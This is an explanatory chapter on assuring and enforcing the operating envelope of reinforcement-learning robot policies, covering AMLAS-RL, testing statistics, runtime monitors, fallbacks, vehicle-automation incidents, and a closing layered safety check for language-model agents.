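A supplier who tests only after training may find that nobody defined what the robot had to achieve. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method for machine learning, AMLAS, so that engineers build the safety argument alongside the policy. The original method sets requirements for a fixed dataset. In the adapted one, AMLAS-RL, the simulator and the training procedure produce the data, so the engineers ask the same four questions about them:

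| Property | Question about training | For the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the simulated inputs match those of the deployed system? | Does the tilt sensor have the same noise and delay? |
| Accuracy | Does the simulator reproduce the real dynamics? | Does a simulated wet floor feel like a real one to the foot? |
| Balance | Does training visit the important situations often enough? | How often does a heavy payload meet a slippery floor? |
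| Completeness | Does the simulator cover the operating domain? | Are there wet patches on dry floors? |

The engineers then write three plans. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how episodes begin and end, and how the team will track progress. The internal test plan describes how the developers will check their own policy. A separate team writes the verification plan to find out when the policy fails, and the developers do not see this plan while they work.

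In their example, a simulated vehicle has to deliver goods without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues required it to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and to collide in at most about 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials with random positions. The verification team ran 500 more, and then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

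| Result | Developers' test | Random verification | Start near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed on average but failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle. The policy would have passed the developers' own test, and a second random test gave nearly the same figures, so the problem appeared only when a difficult region was chosen for testing. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise all three plans.

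The results are less decisive than they look in the table. Both the 57.6% from 250 trials and the developers' 60.2% from 1,000 are within ordinary sampling error of 60%. The time in unsafe zones is clearer evidence, although an average of 16 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20. The example also assumes that the simulator models the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so it does not answer the question about accuracy. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

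### What a reviewer could ask for

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer should document about a whole autonomous system. Developers must validate the scope of the operating domain and its level of detail. For example, the description of an office robot's domain might include "walls", but it also needs to specify their material because some laser sensors cannot detect translucent walls. In the test plan, developers must justify the coverage of individual conditions, their combinations, and rare, dangerous cases. If the tests use a simulator, developers must also justify why it is valid enough to support the claims.

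A reviewer of the inspection robot's record could start with the reason given for each limit. The reason given for the 5 kg limit, "design requirement", explains why the robot should carry that much, but the reviewer would still ask for the trials in which it did. For friction, the reviewer could ask how the supplier arrived at the 0.10 margin and how many worn feet it measured.

The next request would be for hardware evidence, especially close to the limits. If the robot crosses a wet floor with a measured friction of 0.50 299 times without falling, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that crossing is below 1%. This holds only if the crossings resemble independent draws from the conditions the supplier wants to declare. Three hundred crossings of one floor in one afternoon, by one robot with new feet, provide little evidence about other floors. The supplier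 should spread the crossings over several robots, floors and days, and include worn feet. It can then run the simulator under the same conditions and compare how often the robot falls. If the real robot falls in eight of a hundred crossings and the simulated robot in one, there is little reason to trust the simulated results for wet floors.

Independence matters because training teams try many policies. Suppose 20 successive versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, and the team gives each one a fresh test of 300 random trials. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

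$$1 - 0.951^{20} \approx 0.63$$

If a team tests many versions of a policy, one may pass every trial by chance, and the team could honestly submit that version with its perfect result. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the team tested, and have somebody else choose the final trials after the team has stopped changing the policy.

An outside reviewer who knows nothing about simulators may also notice mistakes unrelated to physics. In the published model of the delivery vehicle, state 2 means a collision and state 3 means reaching the goal, but the formulas for checking the requirements swap them. The reported results look sensible, so this is probably an error in the text.

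### When a configuration changes

Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to revise the operating domain when later work reveals something new, but their guidance covers only activities before deployment. The supplier needs its own rule for updates. A sensible one would depend on whether the policy, the robot or the declaration has changed:

| Change | What the supplier repeats |
|---|---|
| Comment in the training file | Nothing, if the policy is identical |
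| New training run with the same ranges | All simulated tests and a short hardware test at the limits |
| Wider pushes in training | The same, since wider ranges can make ordinary walking worse |
| Lowest training friction raised from 0.40 to 0.45 | The same, and a review of the friction limit |
| New motor firmware | Delay measurements and the hardware test, even if the policy is identical |
| Wet patches added to the simulated floor | The same tests as for a new training run, and real steps from dry to wet before the exclusion is lifted |

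With the same margin, raising the lowest training friction to 0.45 would raise the declared minimum from 0.50 to 0.55. A hall with a measured friction of 0.52 would then fall outside the envelope, and someone would have to notify its manager.

### Cost, speed and competence

Testing on hardware is slow. To show on real floors that the robot falls at most once in a thousand rounds, the supplier would need 2,995 rounds without a fall. At 20 minutes each, those rounds would keep one robot walking day and night for about six weeks. Strictly speaking, a new policy would need another six weeks. Most suppliers will have to settle for a weaker claim from hardware tests and support it with simulation, or collect the evidence gradually from robots already in use.

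Review also slows engineers down, and a team that trains several policies a day cannot hold a meeting about each one. The supplier can limit formal review to versions it intends to release and run the simulated tests automatically on the rest. Even so, engineers may put off a useful improvement to avoid reopening the review, which would leave customers with the worse policy for longer.

The hardest objection is that reviewers may not know enough to judge the envelope. A safety engineer may have no idea whether a joint-damping range of 50 to 150% is reasonable, and may approve it to avoid looking ignorant. Hawkins and colleagues want a range of experienced people to review the operating scenarios, and suggest that simulations may help them understand what they are reviewing. But a simulated robot walking steadily across a wet floor looks convincing even when the floor is badly modelled. The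 review therefore needs someone who understands simulators but is not on the training team, and a small company may not employ such a person.

The other reviewers can still judge the declared limits on floors and loads, and ask to see the real robot operate at them. A supplier that cannot afford more testing than this could declare only dry, level floors and payloads up to 4 kg. It would lose the customer with the wet hall, but it could test the narrower range in a few days.

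## Enforcing a declared envelope in operation

Under its record, the inspection robot may walk on floors with a measured friction of 0.50 or more. Suppose a technician measures a corridor in March and finds 0.70. In June a pump leaks there, and the robot walks towards the puddle. The record still excludes wet patches, but that only helps if a person or a system checks the floor against the record in time to act.

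A runtime monitor makes this comparison while the robot is working. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes ODD monitoring from traditional safety monitoring, which concentrates on safety conditions. A traditional monitor might react when the robot's body tilts past 25°, by which time a fall has probably begun. An ODD monitor should react to the puddle while the robot is still upright. The supplier would want both, because the robot can also fall on a permitted floor.

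### Which limits a robot can check

The entries in the record differ in how easily a robot can check them:

| Entry | How to check it | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and firmware version | Compare checksums | Before departure |
| Payload | Weigh it, or add up the forces on the feet while the robot stands still | Before departure |
| Motor strength | Self-test: raise the body and compare motor current with movement | Before departure, but heat and a low battery change it later |
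| Action delay | Compare the timestamps of commands and responses | Continuously |
| Floor slope | Tilt sensor and leg angles | Once the robot stands on the slope |
| Stairs, hoses, mats | Site map and cameras | Usually before contact |
| Floor friction | Slipping feet | After contact |
| Pushes and noise used as training aids | No check possible | Never |

The last row has no check because the record declares no limits for training aids.

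Friction is difficult to measure in operation because a foot that does not slip gives only a lower bound on the coefficient. If the foot pushes sideways with 20% of the force that presses it down and does not slip, the coefficient is at least 0.2. Gentle walking seldom requires a coefficient much higher than that, so the robot may take several steps on a floor with a coefficient of 0.45 without producing any evidence to distinguish it from a floor with a coefficient of 0.90.

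This delay has a cost in distance. Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s and the monitor needs 1.2 s of footfalls to infer that friction is low. The robot travels

$$1\ \text{m/s} \times 1.2\ \text{s} = 1.2\ \text{m}$$

past the edge of the puddle before the monitor responds. If it then takes 0.8 s to slow steadily to a halt, it covers another 0.4 m and stops 1.6 m from the edge, with all four feet in the water. Monitoring detected the ODD exit, but did not prevent it.

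Walking more slowly helps less than the formula suggests. At 0.25 m/s the robot would go only 0.3 m in 1.2 s, but it would also take fewer and gentler steps, so the inference would take longer. A camera can detect a puddle before the robot reaches it. If the software needs 0.2 s to recognise the puddle and the robot needs 0.4 m to stop, the robot has to see it from at least 0.6 m away. But the camera would also flag dry polished floors, because it detects shine. The robot could also test the floor by stopping at the edge and pressing one front foot sideways until the force ratio reaches 0.50 while the other three feet hold. That would check the declared limit directly, but the robot would have to pause wherever the floor looks different.

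### A gate before deployment

Some mismatches are present before the robot sets off, and a supplier can look for them in recorded data. Danesh and colleagues propose Uncertainty-Aware RL (UARL), which they describe as a gatekeeper for deployment. Reinforcement learning often trains a policy alongside a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given state and action. UARL trains several critics and measures how much they disagree.

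Random starting values make the critics differ at first, and training on familiar data brings them together. UARL adds a second dataset, simulated with a wider randomization range, on which it pushes the critics away from good predictions. In simplified form, critic $i$ minimises

$$\underbrace{(Q_i - y_i)^2}_{\text{on familiar data}} \; + \; \lambda\,\underbrace{\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)}_{\text{on the wider data}}$$

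where $Q_i$ is the critic's prediction and $y_i$ its target, the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The first term is smallest when the prediction matches the target. The second is largest then, so it penalises a match on the wider data. Danesh and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01, which makes the penalty negligible once a prediction is off by 0.05. Nothing in the formula makes the critics err in different directions, so the method relies on their different starting points for that.

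The procedure has five steps:

1. The engineers run a safe default controller on the real robot at the target site and log the data.
2. They train a policy and its critics in simulation with a narrow range for one parameter, using data from a slightly wider range for the second term.
3. They compute the variance of the critics' predictions on the site data.
4. If the variance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they add the wider data to the familiar data, widen the range again, and continue training.
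5. When the variance falls below $\tau$, they deploy the policy.

For example, five critics might predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 on familiar data, a variance of 0.02. On data from the site they might predict 7, 8, 10, 12 and 13, a variance of 5.2. The average is 10 in both cases, so a single critic might have given no warning.

The threshold comes from 100 runs in conditions the policy met in training. Danesh and colleagues describe it in one place as the 5th percentile of the variances in those runs and elsewhere as their 95% level. A threshold at the 5th percentile would reject about 95 of the 100 familiar runs, so they presumably mean the 95% level, which would reject about five.

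They tested the gate on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, using ten logged runs. When the added mass in training ranged from −1 to 1 kg, the variance on the logged data was too high, so the gate blocked deployment. After they widened the range to −3 to 3 kg and trained for another thousand steps, all the recorded variances were below the new threshold. They widened the friction range in the same way. The robot then completed every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and resin-coated terrazzo with a 3 kg payload, without a fall or an overloaded motor. The final mass range was narrower than the simulator's default of −5 to 5 kg.

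The hardware test covers only the policy that passed. Danesh and colleagues call the first rejection correct, but they do not report running the rejected policy on the robot, where it might have walked well. Their tests on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant give better evidence that the gate blocks the right policies. They deployed policies from three stages of training regardless of the gate, and those with higher critic variance earned lower returns.

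UARL also depends on the ten runs resembling later use. If the inspection robot's hall is wet on 20% of rounds and the supplier logs ten runs at random times, the chance that none of them includes a wet floor is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

The gate could then pass a policy for a hall based only on data collected while the hall was dry. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can produce overconfident policies. The supplier would also need a default controller that can already walk safely in the wet hall, and a customer who has one may not need a new policy. The method suits a site where a slow, cautious controller works and the customer wants a faster one.

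Danesh and colleagues also show that low disagreement is necessary for a match but does not prove one, because critics can agree by coincidence in conditions that training never covered. UARL also widens one parameter at a time, so heavy payloads on slippery floors could remain rare in training even after the gate had passed the payload and friction ranges separately.

Their account of misjudged ranges explains why a supplier might want such a check. If the simulated masses are all higher than the real one, the policy may hold the body unrealistically high, and the robot tips over. If they are all lower, the robot crouches, so its feet hit things and its joints wear faster. If the simulated floors are too grippy, the policy relies on traction that the real floor does not provide. None of these faults shows up in the simulation returns, because the policy walks well under the wrong physics.

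### Learning to predict an exit

Engineers can also train the monitor itself. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. The engineers building the monitor knew nothing about the images used to train the network. They had a requirement for the whole aircraft, for instance that the error should not exceed 2.5 metres for more than ten time steps, and needed to find the conditions in which TaxiNet would violate it.

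They begin by describing the possible conditions as distributions: times from 6 am to 6 pm, rain in a third of the cases, and a starting position up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. This is very like a randomization configuration, except that the simulator now tests a finished system instead of training it. The description can also include dependencies, so that rain occurs only with certain types of cloud. Then they:

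1. Run many simulations and record whether the aircraft meets the requirement.
2. Discard everything that the real aircraft could not observe reliably in operation. The simulator knows the exact position of every object, but the monitor will not.
3. Cut each recording into short windows, so that the monitor does not depend on how the run began.
4. Label each window by what happens shortly afterwards. The time between window and outcome is the prediction horizon, which should be long enough to carry out the contingency plan.
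5. Resolve contradictions, where identical windows have different labels.
6. Train a classifier on the result, and use it in operation to decide when to switch to a more trustworthy controller, such as a human.

For the second step, Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet should use the weather and the time of day but perhaps not the camera images, because the monitor has to judge the camera's reliability. The window length also matters, because the aircraft recovers from a small patch of skid marks and the monitor should respond only to a long stretch of them.

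*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a tutorial on monitoring neural networks, describes a later version in which the classifier is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A program searches for cases the tree gets wrong and runs further simulations around them. A small decision tree is easier for a reviewer to read than the critics in UARL.

For the inspection robot, the observations might be joint angles, motor currents, slips and the brightness of the floor over the last half second. If the robot takes 0.8 s to stop, the label could record whether it falls within the next 1.5 s. Such a monitor would learn to predict falls rather than detect when the robot leaves the declared envelope. It might let the robot cross a floor with a friction of 0.45 where the gait works, although the record requires 0.50. To enforce the record, engineers would have to label each half-second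 window by whether the declared condition holds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* finds a similar ambiguity in existing work, where some engineers monitor high-level operating conditions and others monitor the ranges and distributions of a learned component's data.

Identical sensor readings can precede different outcomes, which limits what can be predicted from them. Suppose two simulated robots produce the same readings for half a second, one on dry concrete and the other on a wet patch that it has so far crossed gently, and then only one of them falls. A better learning algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart from those readings, so the engineers have to add a sensor, use a longer window of readings, or decide whether they would rather accept false alarms or missed falls.

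A related method in the tutorial predicts the robot's movement and allows for error in the prediction. Suppose a network predicts that the robot's body will stay at least 0.30 m above the floor for the next second, and 95% of its predictions on recordings kept out of training were at most 0.04 m too high. The body will then stay at least 0.26 m above the floor with about 95% probability, which is enough if the limit is 0.25 m. The calculation depends on the new floor resembling those in the recordings, so it is least reliable just after the robot moves onto a different kind of floor.

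Monitors can also check the values of neurons inside a network. One kind in the tutorial records the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training data, adds a small buffer, and raises an alarm when any neuron leaves its interval. Like the box of simulator parameters, this monitor can miss a new combination of values that are each within range. One extension sorts the training data into clusters and sets separate intervals for each cluster.

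Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, compute a degree of confidence instead of an alarm. Their example is the obstacle detector in an automated valet parking system. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and trace the events that could lead to it. They then turn the conditions behind those events into ODD attributes with units and limits, such as light rain, defined as less than 0.25 cm per hour. During operation, a Bayesian network, which links conditions by probabilities, uses live measurements to estimate the detector's expected safety and the uncertainty of that estimate. A supplier could make the robot slow down as confidence falls and stop only below some minimum.

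They also refine the limits by training a decision tree on simulated runs, and the printed result shows why somebody should read such a tree before using it. With the same lighting, fog and sun, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside if there is little rain. Both rules apply at 60 km/h in light rain, perhaps because the printed list omits a branch. Another pair of rules seems to exclude clear air and permit fog, since the accompanying table measures fog by how far one can see. Software would enforce that pair even though an engineer would reject it at once.

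### Estimating hidden parameters while walking

A third approach estimates the parameter itself and compares the estimate with the declared limit. Torfah and colleagues' method allows for this by using a filter to infer, from the available readings, a quantity that no sensor measures. The filter's model need not be precise, although a better one improves the monitor.

Take the simplest version, in which the floor is either dry or wet. Suppose that a foot slips noticeably on 0.5% of footfalls on dry floors and 25% on wet ones, and that before any evidence the chance of a wet floor is 5%. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each footfall:

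$$\frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{dry} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{wet})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{dry})} \times \frac{P(\text{wet})}{P(\text{dry})}$$

One slip multiplies the odds of a wet floor by 0.25/0.005, or 50, which raises the probability from 5% to about 72%. A footfall without a slip multiplies the odds by about 0.75. After two slips in ten footfalls, the probability is about 93%. Ten footfalls take about 1.2 s at eight per second, which could explain a delay like the one in the earlier example.

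A finer version trains a neural network to estimate friction from the last half second of commands and joint movements. Training takes place in the simulator, where the true friction of every floor is known, and the network then runs alongside the policy on the real robot. A network trained only on floors with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 may well output 0.4 on a floor of 0.2, because its training data contained no lower values. If the supplier declared floors down to 0.4, this estimator could never report an exit from the envelope. Its training range has to extend well beyond the declared envelope, even to floors on which the policy itself cannot walk.

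Some policies contain an estimator of this kind to adapt their gait. Its output is often a few unitless numbers, chosen because they help the policy walk. These numbers may reflect friction, payload and motor strength together, so nobody can compare them with a limit of 0.50. To use the estimate for enforcement, a supplier needs a separate output for each declared quantity.

Different causes can also produce similar readings on the robot's own sensors. For example, a heavy payload and weak motors both make the legs sag. If the robot weighed its load before departure, the estimator can attribute any sag the load doesn't explain to the motors. Simple checks before departure therefore improve later estimates of conditions that are hard to measure directly.

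### False alarms and missed exits

Every monitor of an uncertain quantity makes two kinds of error. It can stop the robot inside the envelope, or let it continue outside. With the slip rates above, and with slips independent of one another, three alarm rules perform as follows:

| Alarm after | False alarms on dry floors | Wet floor detected within ten footfalls |
|---|---|---|
| One slip | 144 an hour | 94% |
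| Two slips within ten footfalls | About 6 an hour | 76% |
| Three slips within ten footfalls | About 1 in eight hours | 47% |

On a 20-minute round, the middle rule would stop the robot twice for no reason and take more than a second to detect a quarter of wet floors. The strictest rule would satisfy customers only while the floor was dry. Adding another kind of evidence, such as a camera or the cleaning timetable, would reduce both needless stops and late detections, while moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

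UARL also used critic disagreement as a live monitor in simulation, where it separated familiar from unfamiliar masses and floors much better than ordinary training did. But even a threshold that seems strict can produce frequent false alarms if the monitor checks often. If 5% of ordinary time steps exceeded the threshold, a monitor that checked ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. It would have to wait for several high readings in a row, and the robot would travel farther before the monitor responded.

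The expected rate of false alarms also depends on the distribution assumed for the readings. Engineers often place a threshold three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings are normally distributed, about 0.3% of ordinary ones fall outside, or one false alarm every 37 seconds at ten checks a second. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* recommends using Chebyshev's inequality instead of assuming normality. The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but it guarantees only that at most about 11% of ordinary readings fall outside. In the worst case, the same threshold would give more than one false alarm a second. The tutorial concludes that engineers still lack a rigorous way to design and validate monitors for unfamiliar data.

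A monitor that checks many neurons raises more false alarms. If each of 256 neurons leaves its interval on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, independently of the others, at least one does so on about 23% of inputs. Requiring at least three neurons to leave their intervals before raising an alarm cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.2%, but the monitor then misses unusual conditions that affect only one or two neurons.

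If false alarms stop a robot twice on every round, the site manager will ask for a way to switch the monitor off, and the supplier will probably provide one. The declared envelope would then be documented but no longer enforced. The record should therefore state the supplier's measured false-alarm rate and who may override an alarm.

### When stopping is unsafe

A stopped car usually stays where it is, but a legged robot needs its motors to remain standing, and halfway through a step it may have only two feet on the floor. If the monitor cut the power on a wet floor, it would cause the fall it was meant to prevent. Even a controlled stop needs friction, because braking pushes the feet forwards.

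The supplier has to choose a fallback for each kind of exit:

- On a wet level floor, the robot can shorten its steps, stop with all four feet down, and lower its body. This reduces the height of a fall, and a crouching robot can rest on its belly if the motors overheat.
- On stairs or a steep ramp, lying down may start a slide. It may be safer to continue slowly to the next landing.
- At the edge of a puddle, the robot can step back onto floor that it has just crossed without slipping. After 1.6 m, the way back is as wet as the way it came.
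- If the delay between command and movement has grown too long, every recovery that needs quick reactions is suspect, and the robot should settle down at once.
- In a fire exit or a vehicle lane, a stationary robot is itself a hazard, and somebody has to be able to move it.

Such a fallback brings the robot to its version of a minimal risk condition. The fallback usually runs outside the declared envelope, so the supplier needs separate trials in which the robot enters a wet patch at full speed and then tries to stop. The requirement for the fallback can be weaker, perhaps that the robot does not fall on anyone, but somebody has to write it down.

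In automated driving, a fallback meant to reduce risk has caused serious harm. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is safe after most minor collisions, but the car's software had misclassified this collision as minor. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind.

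Stopping can also cause trouble when many machines do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that these requests had piled up. It suspended the service, then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A supplier with thirty robots on one site should check what happens if a leaking roof makes all of them request help from the same operator.

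### Limits that makers declared but did not enforce

Drivers can use an assistance system outside its limits when only the manual states them. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had warned drivers about where and how to use Autopilot, but the car let them use it elsewhere. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that drivers may misuse automation that does not restrict itself to the conditions it was designed for. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in such restrictions. Tesla shortened the time before the car warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel, which addresses attention but does not limit where drivers can use the system.

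In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot struck a crossing lorry on a Florida highway, again killing its driver. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions among the contributing causes. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for having no way to verify that manufacturers had built in such limits. Tesla argued that an operational design domain does not restrict a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. J3016 also leaves that decision to the driver. But General Motors had already confined its Super Cruise system to highways on its own map, so enforcement by location was technically possible.

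Tesla made its largest change after an NHTSA investigation. In December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature outside controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not confine the feature to those highways.

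NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after identifying 467 crashes that fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Car struck something that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 |
| Car left the road in low traction, for example on a wet surface | 145 |
| Car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the steering | 111 |

Almost a third therefore involved friction, the hardest quantity to check in advance. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed and partly because drivers could reverse some of the changes.

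Driverless taxi services refuse trips outside their service area, so recent cases mostly concern conditions inside the declared domain. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars repeatedly passing school buses that had stopped for children. A monitor that compared the time and location with Waymo's declared domain would not have flagged any of those trips. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading, a time-of-day limit that would have been easy to enforce. Waymo instead changed its software and, in December 2025, filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

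The two groups of cases call for different remedies. Tesla could have used map data to enforce a limit it had already written down. Waymo's declared domain was enforceable but included a situation its cars handled badly, a fault that testing and review should find. An inspection robot could have both faults if its supplier excluded ramps only in the manual and permitted wet floors without testing the robot on them.

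### An ODD check for language-model agents

Some researchers now apply envelope enforcement to agents built on language models, which turn a person's instructions into plans and carry them out through software tools or a robot. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single safeguard can check such an agent, because the information needed for the checks arrives at different times. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the applicable rules. The second uses sensor data to check whether current conditions are within the agent's operational design domain, and the third controls the movements as they happen.

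In one example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. The ODD check blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use a dim corridor at reduced speed. The robot's ODD covers access rights and privacy as well as physical conditions. The check also sets how much freedom the agent has, including which tools it may use and how long it may act before the next check.

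Each layer carries a probability that its guarantee holds. If all three hold with a probability of at least 99%, then whatever the dependence between them, all hold together with a probability of at least

$$1 - (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97$$

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody yet knows how to obtain the 99%. Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems how to estimate these probabilities from runs that are not independent, how to maintain them as conditions drift, and how to extend them to several agents. They cite tests in which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, and say that such results are consistent with their argument but do not prove it. The ODD verdict is a yes or no, but it depends on an estimate of the world, so the care robot would still need a way to detect that the corridor floor is wet.
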